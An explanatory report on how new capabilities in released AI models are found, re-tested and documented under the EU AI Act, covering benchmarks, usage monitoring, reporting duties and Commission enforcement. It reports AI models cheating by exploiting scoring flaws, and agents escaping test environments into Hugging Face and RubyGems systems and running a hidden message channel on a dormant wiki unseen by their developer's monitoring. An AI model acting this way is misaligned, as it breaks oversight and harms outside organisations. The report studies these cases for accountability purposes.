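| Model and prompt | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, told to think step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4, asked only for an answer | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5, told to think step by step | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5, asked only for an answer | 50.5% | 60.4% |

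This balanced test supports part of the criticism. The June version of GPT-4 called 98.7% of the numbers composite, so it was barely distinguishing primes from composites. (Chen and his co-authors print 99.7%, an error in adding 49.9 and 48.8.) But the March version did much better than guessing, which contradicts the claim that all four versions were equally bad. The researchers also read the March version's working on eight numbers and found that it reached the right conclusion on seven, mostly by sound steps.

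GPT-4's score seems to have dropped mainly because the model stopped following the instruction to think step by step. Its average reply shrank from 638 characters to about 4, just enough for a yes or no. Without the steps, even the March version scored only 59.6%, so most of its skill depended on writing them out. GPT-4 also fell from 83.6% to 35.2% on a second task, counting "happy numbers" in a short range (numbers that reach 1 when repeatedly replaced by the sum of their squared digits), and its replies again became very short.

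Whether the June version had lost a capability therefore depends on whether a different prompt could have made it write out the steps, which a test with one step-by-step prompt cannot show. In an October summary, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) maintained that there was no evidence of lost capability and that users needed slightly different prompts to bring it out. A company whose software relied on the old prompt would have suffered the drop whether or not the capability was lost, so a technical file should record the drop as a change in behaviour, along with the prompt.

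The same mistake can make a capability seem to appear. Suppose the recruitment company tests its model every month on 100 cover letters by applicants with dyslexia, and the score jumps from 0% to 100%. The model may have learned to detect dyslexia, or it may have started to answer "yes" for every letter. The company can tell which only if the test also includes letters by applicants without dyslexia. A good repeated test also uses several wordings of each question, because a model can improve on one wording and get worse on another.

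Frequent benchmarks also cost much more than change detection. DailyBench tested five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A large provider could easily pay that, but a full set of safety tests costs far more, and a small company that uses several models may be able to afford only a monthly check. Questions from public benchmarks can also end up in training data, and a higher score may then show only that the model has seen the answers. Above all, a fixed benchmark cannot detect an ability it was not designed to test.

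### Testing again with better elicitation

Re-evaluation with fresh elicitation tests an old model again with the latest prompts, tools, scaffolds and budgets. If the model has not changed, only a new way of using it can reveal a capability that earlier tests missed. Epoch AI re-evaluated GPT-6 Astra in this way when it made extra attempts at Erdős's problems.

A tester has to control what changes between the two evaluations. To find out whether the provider has changed the model, the tester should use the same method as before. To find out whether people can now do more with the same model, the tester should keep the snapshot fixed and improve the method. If both change at once, the tester cannot attribute the difference to either. A careful re-evaluation therefore includes two runs on the model now being served, one with the old method and one with the best method available:

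| Result with the old method | Result with the new method | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | Same as before | No sign of a change on these tasks |
| Same as before | Higher | Better elicitation of a model that has probably not changed |
| Higher | Same as the old method's new result | The model, or the software around it, has changed |
| Higher | Higher still | Both |

The best-known series of measurements on new models is the time-horizon tracker run by METR, a non-profit organisation in the United States that tests AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) expresses what a model can do as the length of task, in the working time of a skilled person, that it completes half the time. METR estimates this as follows:

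1. Collect tasks, mostly in software, and estimate how long each takes a skilled person.
2. Have an AI agent attempt each task several times, and record the successes.
3. Fit a curve to the success rate, p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
4. Report h, since p is exactly one half when t equals h.

The tracker needs tasks that the model fails. If an agent completes nearly all of them, the curve does not fall to one half within the data, and h becomes a guess about longer, untested tasks. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the tracker could fail to measure even large gains in a model beyond that point. METR could add longer tasks, but it would have to find out how long they take people, and timing people on month-long tasks is slow and expensive.

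Cheating by models has also made scoring a problem. A model cheats when it gets credit without doing the task as intended, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. Counting these runs as successes rather than failures raises the estimate. Only the 11.3-hour estimate is within the range that METR considers reliable.

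A technical file that quotes one of these figures should record the cheating as well as the scoring rule. An agent that can find and exploit a flaw in a scoring program has shown a skill that may matter for cybersecurity, and counting those runs only as failures would leave that skill out of the record.

Larger token budgets can lengthen such estimates several times over, as they did in the AI Security Institute's tests, so evaluators need to retest models with both the old budget and the current one. Re-evaluations also cost more than the other methods because each can take skilled staff several weeks, so providers will repeat them only occasionally.

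The Code's Measure 3.2 requires evaluations to include open-ended testing to find "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". No other EU rule comes as close to requiring a search for unlisted abilities. It applies to the full risk assessment but not to the lighter checks that signatories run at other times. A provider could therefore go a long time after release testing only for abilities it already knows about.

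Testers try only what occurs to them. The independent evaluators under Measure 3.5 can widen the search because they have different interests, and users unintentionally widen it further.

### Studying how people use the model

A provider that runs its own service can look for new capabilities in its users' conversations. There are millions of these, and they include tasks that testers might not think of. But people write about their health, families and employers, and reading these messages would invade their privacy. Providers have therefore developed software that summarises the conversations, so that staff see patterns instead of individual messages.

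Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in December 2024. It uses Claude to analyse conversations with Claude in four steps:

1. Claude extracts a few facts from each conversation, such as the topic, the task and the language.
2. Software groups conversations with similar descriptions.
3. Claude writes a title and summary for each group, under instructions to leave out private details. The system drops groups that contain too few people or conversations.
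4. Claude arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

Anthropic applied Clio to one million conversations. To check its accuracy, the company made up 19,476 conversations in several languages with known topics, and Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Clio also revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation had broken the rules, but the pattern across accounts was clear. This kind of analysis can therefore help with the problem, described earlier, of many copies of a model working together through sessions that look unrelated.

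The 94% figure was measured on common topics in artificial data, so it is weak evidence of how well the system would find something rare and new. Clio's privacy rule makes this harder because it hides small groups, and the first people to discover a capability are usually few. If six recruiters have noticed that the model can infer dyslexia, the system may discard their conversations to protect them. The ability will show up once thousands of people use it, but by then it will already be well known. A lower minimum group size would reveal new uses earlier but give users less privacy.

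In 2025, Google researchers proposed Urania, a system similar to Clio that adds carefully measured random noise. The noise mathematically limits how much any one conversation can affect the published summary, a guarantee known as differential privacy. This protects users better than an instruction to a language model, but it also tends to obscure rare uses. The automated grader that OpenAI ran over real ChatGPT traffic, in its study of simulated deployment, can find a rare behaviour that Clio would hide, but only if someone has told the grader what to look for.

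When an ability is rare, most of the alarms from even an accurate grader will be false. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 shows the ability, and that the grader flags 90% of those but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it will correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so fewer than 1% of its alarms will be real. Staff could check the flagged conversations with a more careful grader or read a sample of them, but reading them raises the privacy problem again.

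Logs also rarely show whether a reply was correct. If they show that the model often comments on applicants' health, the provider could test whether it can assess health accurately, using invented or consenting applicants whose health is known.

The data may not include the recruitment tool's conversations, since OpenAI's study, for example, left out such traffic. The software company receives every letter and ranking, so it can more easily notice that the model comments on health. It would also have to protect the privacy of applicants, who probably do not expect anyone to search their letters for what the model can infer about them.

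When people run a downloaded model on their own computers, the provider can learn about its capabilities only from what those users publish or report. This evidence is skewed, because people readily post impressive results but those who use a model for fraud have good reason to hide it. Evaluators can partly compensate by testing the published weights themselves, with the fine-tuning and tools that outsiders are likely to use.

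The table compares what each method can notice.

| Method | A changed model | A new capability in an unchanged model | A capability used only outside the provider's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers over time | Yes, often cheaply, but not whether any ability has changed | No | No, though it can show that another host's copy differs from the original |
| Repeating a benchmark | Yes, if the change affects the benchmark's tasks | No, unless testers add new tasks or prompts | No, unless testers happen to include the same task |
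| Testing again with better elicitation | Yes, if testers also repeat the old method | Yes, for abilities that they think to look for | Yes, if testers try the same tools or fine-tuning as the users |
| Studying use on the provider's service | Sometimes, if the pattern of use or misbehaviour shifts | Yes, if enough people use it or someone has told the grader to look for it | No |
| Following public sources and user reports | Sometimes, if users complain | Yes, if someone reports it | Yes, if users publish what they have done |

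## Reports after release and regulators' powers to demand them

A provider that learns of a new ability in a released model can update its technical file without any regulator seeing the change, because authorities receive the file only on request. Regulators learn of the ability if a rule requires the provider to report it, or if they use their power to demand information. EU reporting duties mostly depend on incidents and dates, not capabilities. The power to demand information is broader, but the European Commission could not enforce it against model providers until 2 August 2026.

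### What sets off a duty to report

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The article sets no deadline in days, but the Code of Practice gives its signatories five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025.

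The table sets these deadlines beside the other occasions on which a model's provider has to pass on information about it.

| Rule | What the provider passes on | Who receives it | Deadline | What sets off the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 55 | Report on a serious incident | AI Office | Without undue delay | An incident |
| Code of Practice | Report on a cybersecurity breach | AI Office | Five days | An incident |
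| Code of Practice | Report on serious harm | AI Office | Fifteen days | Harm |
| Code of Practice | Updated Model Report | AI Office | Five business days after internal approval | Grounds to think that the safety case no longer holds |
| Code of Practice | Regular update for the most capable models | AI Office | At least every six months, with exceptions | The calendar |
| Article 53 | Technical file on the model | AI Office or a national authority | When asked | A request |
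| Code of Practice | Further information on capabilities | Firms that build on the model | 14 days in most cases | A request |

A new capability does not trigger any of these duties by itself. The duty to update the Model Report comes closest, since a newly found ability can undermine the safety case. Suppose users discover that a released model can break into company networks when they give it a better scaffold. The provider has no incident to report until somebody uses the scaffold in an attack, but it would probably have to revise its Model Report, which would inform the AI Office of the ability. If users discover that the same model can infer dyslexia from cover letters, the safety case would probably still hold, so the AI Office might not find out. The fifteen-day deadline could apply later if the recruitment tool had turned applicants away because of the inference and this counted as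 serious harm to their rights.

Article 73 creates a separate duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems. The maker of the recruitment tool would have this duty and would deal mostly with national authorities, which supervise systems that a firm has built on another company's model.

Some American states have also passed laws. California's SB 53 requires reports on new or substantially modified models, summaries of internal use, and incident reports. New York has the RAISE Act, and Illinois's SB 315 includes audits from 2028. California's wording has the same weakness as the EU's "substantial modification": a prompting technique that users discover would not trigger a new model report, because it does not modify the model. An audit could catch such a technique if the auditors test the model as well as the company's procedures. California's summaries of internal use cover the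 period before release, which most public documents omit. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

These state laws may still not cover some serious incidents. In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Fortune (2026) reports that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told the magazine that the transparency laws passed so far would not cover them. OpenAI has promised a voluntary disclosure framework, but Johnston would rather see legislators expand the existing laws so that the public hears of the next incident at any company.

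Developers also write periodic reports under their own policies, such as Anthropic's Risk Reports under its 2026 policy. Because these reports follow a schedule, they can cover capabilities that have harmed nobody, but the company sets the schedule and can change it.

### Incidents without measurable harm

One incident in 2026 did not fit any of the reporting deadlines well. OpenAI's agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. They stole nothing, and nobody has shown any measurable harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that this was neither clearly a security breach nor clearly serious harm. OpenAI classed it as misalignment, meaning model behavior that the developer did not intend. When its models broke into the systems of Hugging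 Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI instead followed its usual procedure for security incidents. How a company labels an incident can therefore determine whether a deadline applies.

OpenAI filed a report about the wiki incident. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that it had arrived but would not say when. The date matters because the incident happened in the spring, and OpenAI confirmed it publicly only on 5 September. It is also unclear which obligation OpenAI filed the report under.

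Commission officials said at the end of July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about that month's incidents before the public heard of them, according to The Financial Express. But Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, writes that the Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about a May incident in which its models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems.

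Outside researchers found the agents on the wiki after OpenAI's monitoring and the AI Office had both missed them. A duty to report does little when the provider has not noticed anything. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance adds that a report by the party at fault does not verify anything, and that a second account of the Hugging Face breach exists only because Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. A newly discovered capability usually has no victim who could give a second account. If a provider's own tests show that a model can infer people's health from their writing, the provider may be the only one who knows.

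### The Commission's powers, step by step

European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced the start of enforcement for general-purpose models. The Commission acts through the AI Office, and its powers run roughly from the mildest to the most severe:

1. **Alerts (Article 90).** A scientific panel can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. It consists of 60 independent experts, whose fields, according to the European Commission, include capability evaluation and emergent systemic risks.
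2. **Requests for information (Article 91).** The Commission can require a provider to hand over its documentation and anything else it needs to show that it complies with Articles 53 and 55. Each request has to specify the information, set a deadline and warn of possible fines.
3. **Evaluations (Article 92).** If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself.
4. **Corrective measures (Article 93).** The Commission can request changes that reduce a risk. In serious cases it can restrict a model's availability in the EU, or have the provider withdraw or recall it.
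5. **Fines (Article 101).** The maximum is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. According to a law firm's account on Mondaq, a provider can be fined for ignoring a request, answering it misleadingly or obstructing an evaluation. The Commission must establish that the breach was intentional or negligent, and it sets the amount according to the breach's nature, gravity and duration. The need to show intent or negligence should protect a provider that tested its model well and still missed an ability, but a provider that received several reports of the ability and did not update its documentation would find it harder to deny negligence.

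A request for information can reveal a capability missing from the record only if the provider knows about it and is willing to describe it accurately. In an evaluation, the AI Office can use its own prompts, tools and budget to look for capabilities the provider never found. According to Mondaq, the Office escalates to an evaluation when the information it has gathered is insufficient. A confident and complete answer about the wrong tests might therefore delay the Office's use of the only power that could show those tests were wrong.

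The responsible authority depends on who built the product. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models and systems that companies build on their own models. National authorities supervise most other systems. If the model infers dyslexia both in its developer's chatbot and in the recruitment tool, the AI Office would examine the model and the chatbot, and a national authority would examine the tool. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can also inspect a provider's premises and interview people. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview AI companies' staff.

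The software company can start this process. Under Article 89(2), a firm that builds on a model can complain to the AI Office that the model's provider has broken the Act, for example by failing to share information. According to Mondaq, a complaint settles nothing by itself but can give the Office the factual basis for an inquiry. If the recruitment company discovered the dyslexia problem and then learned that its supplier had known about it for a year, a complaint would be its obvious remedy, though it might hesitate to complain about a supplier whose model its product needs.

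### The requests of August 2026

The Commission used its power under Article 91 within a month. The better date for the first requests is 24 August, given by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had already reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. The Commission may have sent some requests later that week.

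The requests dealt with two subjects. More than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training content had to provide one and explain how they comply with copyright law. A smaller set, which went to unnamed developers of the most advanced models, covered safety and security. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that these did not go to every such developer, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) relays a press report on what the Commission asked about:

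- protection against the theft of a model, whether by people or by other AI systems;
- the security of the physical infrastructure;
- the access that outside evaluators receive, and what the company does about their safety recommendations;
- how the company monitors the use of its models after release.

The last two subjects bear directly on late discoveries. A company that gives evaluators a week with a filtered model will learn less than one that gives them the version with the fewest safeguards. The question about recommendations is also useful because an evaluator may report an ability that the provider never documents. But a provider could answer all these questions without naming any capability found after release. The Commission could have asked for a list of such discoveries, with the date of each and the documentation entry the provider changed as a result.

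Mätzler writes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than the title suggests. The title could mislead recipients about whether they must reply. According to Mondaq, a provider may ignore a "simple" request about an AI system, though it can be fined for a misleading answer. Requests about general-purpose models fall under Article 91 instead, and Mondaq lists ignoring them as a ground for a fine.

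By October, Regnier would say only that the rules had already made providers hand over information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, from the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, reported that Virkkunen had confirmed the inquiry at a summit in Dublin and that the two companies had received requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. The August requests covered the same subjects, so it is unclear how much of this was new. *OpenAI e Anthropic nel mirino UE*, from another Italian site, TecnoAndroid, cautions that the Commission has not officially announced a formal proceeding. None of these accounts mentions a finding, a corrective measure or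 a fine.

Risto Uuk, who heads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, called the Commission's requests for training-data summaries "a necessary first step" but not enough to enforce the Act. The same seems true of the safety requests, which can show what a provider does to find new capabilities but not whether it has found them.

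### Models that cause harm during testing

The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic depends partly on whether the AI Act applies to a model that its developer was still testing. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing or development activity on AI systems or models before they are "placed on the market" or put into service. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that it had never released.

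Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act, conclude that the current rules do not cover the research, testing or development phase, which they told AFP leaves Europeans unprotected (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around a product's arrival on the market, and a research model that breaks into a company's servers has not reached the market.

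The Commission disagrees, though it has explained its position in different ways. It told Soares that the duties on advanced models cover a model's whole lifecycle, from pre-training until the provider retires it. Regnier told AFP that the Commission can enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a provider suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market. Punto Informatico cites a Commission official who said that the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply once a model got out and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Regnier's and the official's statements are compatible, since both require an effect on the EU market. The statement to Soares is broader, because a model's lifecycle includes tests that never affect anyone outside the provider.

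How strong the Commission's case is depends on which model caused the harm:

| Model under test | Does the Act apply if it causes harm? |
|---|---|
| A new version of a model already on sale in the EU | Probably, because the Commission's guidelines treat later development as part of the same model's lifecycle |
| An unreleased model that affects a company in the EU | Disputed, because the Commission relies on the effect and its critics on the exemption for testing |
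| An unreleased model that affects only companies elsewhere | Probably not, even on Regnier's description |

Apollo Research offers another argument for the disputed case. The Act also covers systems that a provider puts into service and systems whose output somebody uses in the EU, so Apollo Research argues that it can apply once a developer deploys a system internally or staff in the EU use its output. A developer whose own engineers rely on an unreleased model every day is arguably no longer just testing it. This argument would not cover a model that was still only being tested when it escaped.

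Punto Informatico expects that the Commission's broad reading could lead to its first court cases with the companies. A court might well find the official's version attractive, since it would not cover ordinary tests. Tests are meant to find dangerous abilities, and developers might run fewer of them if every alarming result created a legal duty. But the exemption's text makes no exception for a test that goes wrong, which gives a company a serious argument.

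Part of this dispute may not matter for signatories of the Code, because they may have to update a Model Report when the model "or a similar one" has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss. If an unreleased model breaks into a network and the company sells a similar one, the company has to consider whether its report on the released model is still accurate. The exemption for testing does not remove this duty, because the duty concerns a product on the market. The company could still avoid it by arguing that the two models are not similar.

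### Access to models, and the people to test them

The Commission's right to evaluate models is new, and so far its use has depended on the companies' cooperation. In May 2026, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model, while Anthropic had not given it access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos. AFP later reported that it took months for the EU to test the model, following export control orders by the US government. An EU official admitted that this could happen again.

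Anthropic did not give the British institute access to Mythos 5.1 before the model's launch on 1 September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Later that month the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. The institute did test GPT-6 Astra before its release. Its results had been the clearest public evidence that two versions of Mythos Preview differed in ability, so an interruption in its access would leave a gap in the record.

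The Commission, unlike the institute, can fine a company that obstructs an evaluation. This power works well against a reluctant developer, but it is much less effective when an export control order bars the company from cooperating, because the company cannot comply with both governments' conflicting demands.

Staffing is a second constraint. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, and AFP reported about 125 in the whole AI Office. Fortune reported in July that the Office was taking on another 38. A Pour Demain report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

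Evaluators are scarce, perhaps because evaluations take so long. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations and names four systemic risks that every signatory must consider. A team that tested one model for each risk in turn would need roughly 80 business days, or about four months. By then the provider may have changed the model, and the team would have looked only for those four risks. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governing AI agents needs deep technical expertise and costly institutions that governments currently struggle to provide.

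Defenders of the system can reply that the Office does not have to find everything itself. It can draw on the 60 experts of the scientific panel, which held a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped their developers' control. Mätzler lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for firms that build on models. The whistleblower tool could be the most useful for learning about capabilities, since an employee may know of a test result that the company left out of its documents. Hungary has also proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading developers.

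The Office still needs people to act on the information these channels bring in, and it has to choose its cases. Laura Lazaro Cabrera, a director at the digital rights organisation Center for Democracy & Technology, told Euronews (2026) that the Commission should not spend its resources only on cyberattacks and loss of control. She also wants it to ask whether providers have adequately considered fundamental rights. The dyslexia case, for example, would never make headlines like those of the summer, and an office with 36 evaluators could easily never get to it.

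The Office may also be reluctant to use the powers it has. The EU official who spoke to AFP admitted that the bloc might hesitate to enforce them fully against American companies because Europe depends on US technology. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider threatened with restrictions could say that it had fixed the problem, or had shut the model down and was using another. He suggests that regulators specify in advance which measures they could require, perhaps including limits on internet access until a company has solved its safety problems.

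Even a well-staffed office with full access would depend on judgements made inside the companies. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) gives an example from the GPT-6 Astra system card. The model sometimes refused tasks during capability tests, and OpenAI counted those refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the tasks. This choice was cautious, and OpenAI disclosed it. Another company could count refusals as failures and report a lower capability for a model that behaved identically. To compare two such reports, the AI Office needs each company's scoring rule, which it can demand under Article 91.

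### Reports that go out of date

A product may change before anyone reads a scheduled report on it. The Code's six-month interval is long enough for a product to change several times. DeepSeek put ten releases behind the name deepseek-chat in nineteen months, an average of about three every six months. Users can also discover new capabilities at any time between reports.

More frequent reports would cost more and might contain less, since a company can repeat only its quicker tests every few weeks. The rules instead rely on events, such as an incident or a failed safety case, to prompt reports between regular updates. This works better for dangerous abilities than for others, because an ability that doesn't undermine a safety case isn't reported until the next regular update, if there is one.

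An old report keeps some of its value if it names the model snapshot and the test conditions, because the AI Office can then ask what has changed since.

### Secrets and attackers

Companies have good reason not to publish everything they find, because an account of how users drew out a dangerous ability may include a prompt that anyone could copy. Giving regulators the access they want carries a similar risk. When journalists asked Regnier in May how the Commission would keep a model like Mythos out of the wrong hands, he said only that it would take the necessary precautions.

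The usual reply, as with a log of changes, is to give the regulator more detail than the public. Officials already have a duty of confidentiality, and members of the scientific panel sign a declaration to the same effect. For the network-attack example, the AI Office would need the scaffold and the prompts to reproduce the result. Firms that build on the model would need to know which versions have the ability and which restrictions reduce it. The public could learn the date, the type of ability and the affected version, none of which helps an attacker much.

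Secrecy also has a downside when the ability is harmless to publish. Disclosing that a model infers dyslexia from cover letters would harm nobody and would benefit applicants. But if the provider discloses this only to the AI Office, in a confidential answer to a request, neither the applicants nor the recruitment company will hear of it from the provider.

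## Proposed formats for records that change with the model

The EU's forms give developers little room to record newly discovered capabilities. Researchers have proposed several formats that developers could use alongside the legally required files. No law requires these formats, and in every trial described below, the format's designers ran the test themselves.

### What developers publish now

Developers often publish a dated addendum to the original system card when they release a variant of an existing model, as Anthropic did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI for GPT-5-Codex. The addendum leaves the original text intact, but it normally accompanies a new product, so there may be no addendum when a user discovers a capability between releases. Developers also revise model cards in place, which can erase the earlier wording. Abraham and Bucknall sometimes had to recover old documentation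 from the Internet Archive, using copies from one, three, six and twelve months before they scored the providers. Changelogs keep earlier entries, but most entries concern new models and prices.

Hugging Face logs changes to each model's files, including its card. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, collected the platform's public cards, discussions and change notes up to September 2026. About two thirds of the platform's 3 million models had a card, counting empty ones. Models had almost 11 logged changes on average, but a change can affect any file, so this figure does not show how often developers revise their cards.

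The cards that exist are often incomplete. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues summarise earlier studies, including the analysis of 32,000 model cards, which found that developers rarely filled in the limitations section. Another group compared 100 cards with Annex IV of the AI Act and found that most gave technical details but little about safety. Popularity also seems to affect documentation. In a study of datasets, 86% of the 100 most downloaded had documentation, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. An ability in a little-used model is therefore less likely to be publicly documented.

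Only 1,394 of about 4.2 million cards (0.033%) mentioned the AI Act, a month after fines for model providers became possible. About four fifths of these mentions were short statements in which the owner claimed to comply or passed the duty to users, without explaining how anyone would comply. One owner argued that the Act's rules for general-purpose models did not apply because training had taken less than 10^23 FLOP, but that figure comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines. The low count does not prove that developers are breaking the law, because many of the models are probably too narrow for the general-purpose rules, open models have exemptions, and a developer can document a model properly without naming the Act.

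### Formats designed for revision

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, designed a document for systems that keep learning from their results. They argue that it also suits chatbots with fixed weights, because a chatbot's effects on its users can change after release. A Reward Report has six sections, on the system's basic details, the goal it optimises, the people and institutions it affects, its implementation, its evaluation and its maintenance. The evaluation section includes the question of whether anyone has observed unexpected behaviour since deployment, which is the obvious place for a late discovery. The maintenance section has three fields:

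- the reporting cadence, which is how often the designers will revisit the report, and why;
- the update triggers, which are events that reopen it early, such as a safety measure leaving its permitted range;
- the changelog, which records each update, its date and the reason for it in light of earlier reports.

Gilbert and colleagues argue that publishing a new model card after every change would not be enough, because model cards leave out why the designers chose a method, what they expected from it and what evidence would make them reconsider. A Reward Report for the recruitment tool might include the company's expectation that the model would comment only on an applicant's experience. The dyslexia discovery would contradict that expectation, and the company would explain in the changelog what it now believed.

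The researchers wrote a sample report on BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot that used feedback from its users, after corresponding with its designers. They also covered a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic-control project. These examples show that the form can be filled in for very different systems, but not that a company would keep it current for years. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) suggests that such a document could draw on users' comments. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposes making it part of conformity assessments, which the EU has not done.

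A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) adapts methods from self-driving cars to keep such an argument up to date, partly by automation. The developer breaks the argument into claims and links them to measurable indicators. When an indicator crosses its limit, the software shows which parts of the argument have lost support, and staff revise them. Suppose a developer had claimed that its model completes a simulated network attack in no more than four of ten runs. The early Claude Mythos Preview, with three successes, would have satisfied the claim, but the later checkpoint, with six, would have required staff to revise it.

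Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the method on a template about cyberattacks, not on a product in use. The method's main weakness for capabilities discovered late is that every indicator belongs to a claim somebody has already written. A safety case for the recruitment tool would probably have had no indicator for dyslexia before the first recruiter noticed it. The list of conditions in a Model Report is a manual version of the same idea.

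*TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) provides templates for the AI Act's technical file. Separate templates for data, models and applications refer to each other instead of repeating the same content. Every saved version stays fixed, so an inspector can reconstruct what the file contained on a given day. The application template has room for monitoring logs, incident reports and records of retraining. Firms that build on the model can contribute to the "Known Usages" section of the model template. The recruitment company could describe the dyslexia problem there, which would inform the model's provider even though no EU rule obliges the company to do so.

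Lucaj and colleagues filled in the templates for a dataset of skin tones, a system that monitors construction sites for danger, and ALiSNet, a model that outlines a person's body for clothing sizes. The ALiSNet file records that the model does worse on some body shapes, but that its average error on them is still smaller than a trained measurer's. The researchers interviewed 15 people, mostly from industry. Eight worried about repeating information across templates, and seven thought the full set could overwhelm someone with a narrower task. One said that developers find it hard to predict inappropriate uses. For the same reason, the first version of any file will omit some capabilities.

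### Formats for reporting a test

Once somebody suspects a new capability, the developer has to test for it and describe the test well enough for others to judge it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. They cover the threat the test concerns, the test's construction and scoring, elicitation, results, comparison with people, and interpretation. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion.

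The criteria on elicitation and results are the most useful for capabilities that are discovered late. The developer must report the exact version tested, the active safeguards, the prompts, tools and scaffold, the limits on time or tokens, the number of runs and the margin of error. It should also report results under other conditions. In an invented example, the same model scores 47.3% with the standard method, 52.6% with a better scaffold, and 63.7% with that scaffold, a larger time or token budget and the best of five answers. If a user later reached 60%, readers of the report would know that this could happen without a change to the model.

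*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate STREAM, so the scores reflect practice without it. The best score any report earned on each criterion was full for 8 of the 23 criteria and partial for another 8. None of the reports gave full details of elicitation or named a concrete result that would overturn its conclusions. Scores for individual tests were lower, and no test in the Gemini report met more than 5 of the 19 criteria that applied to it.

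One case from Reed and colleagues shows how a test's format can hide a capability. The Virology Capabilities Test presents problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, later used a harder version in which the model must pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached its ceiling. A record of the format and score would still be true, but a claim that o3 was no better than o1 would have been wrong.

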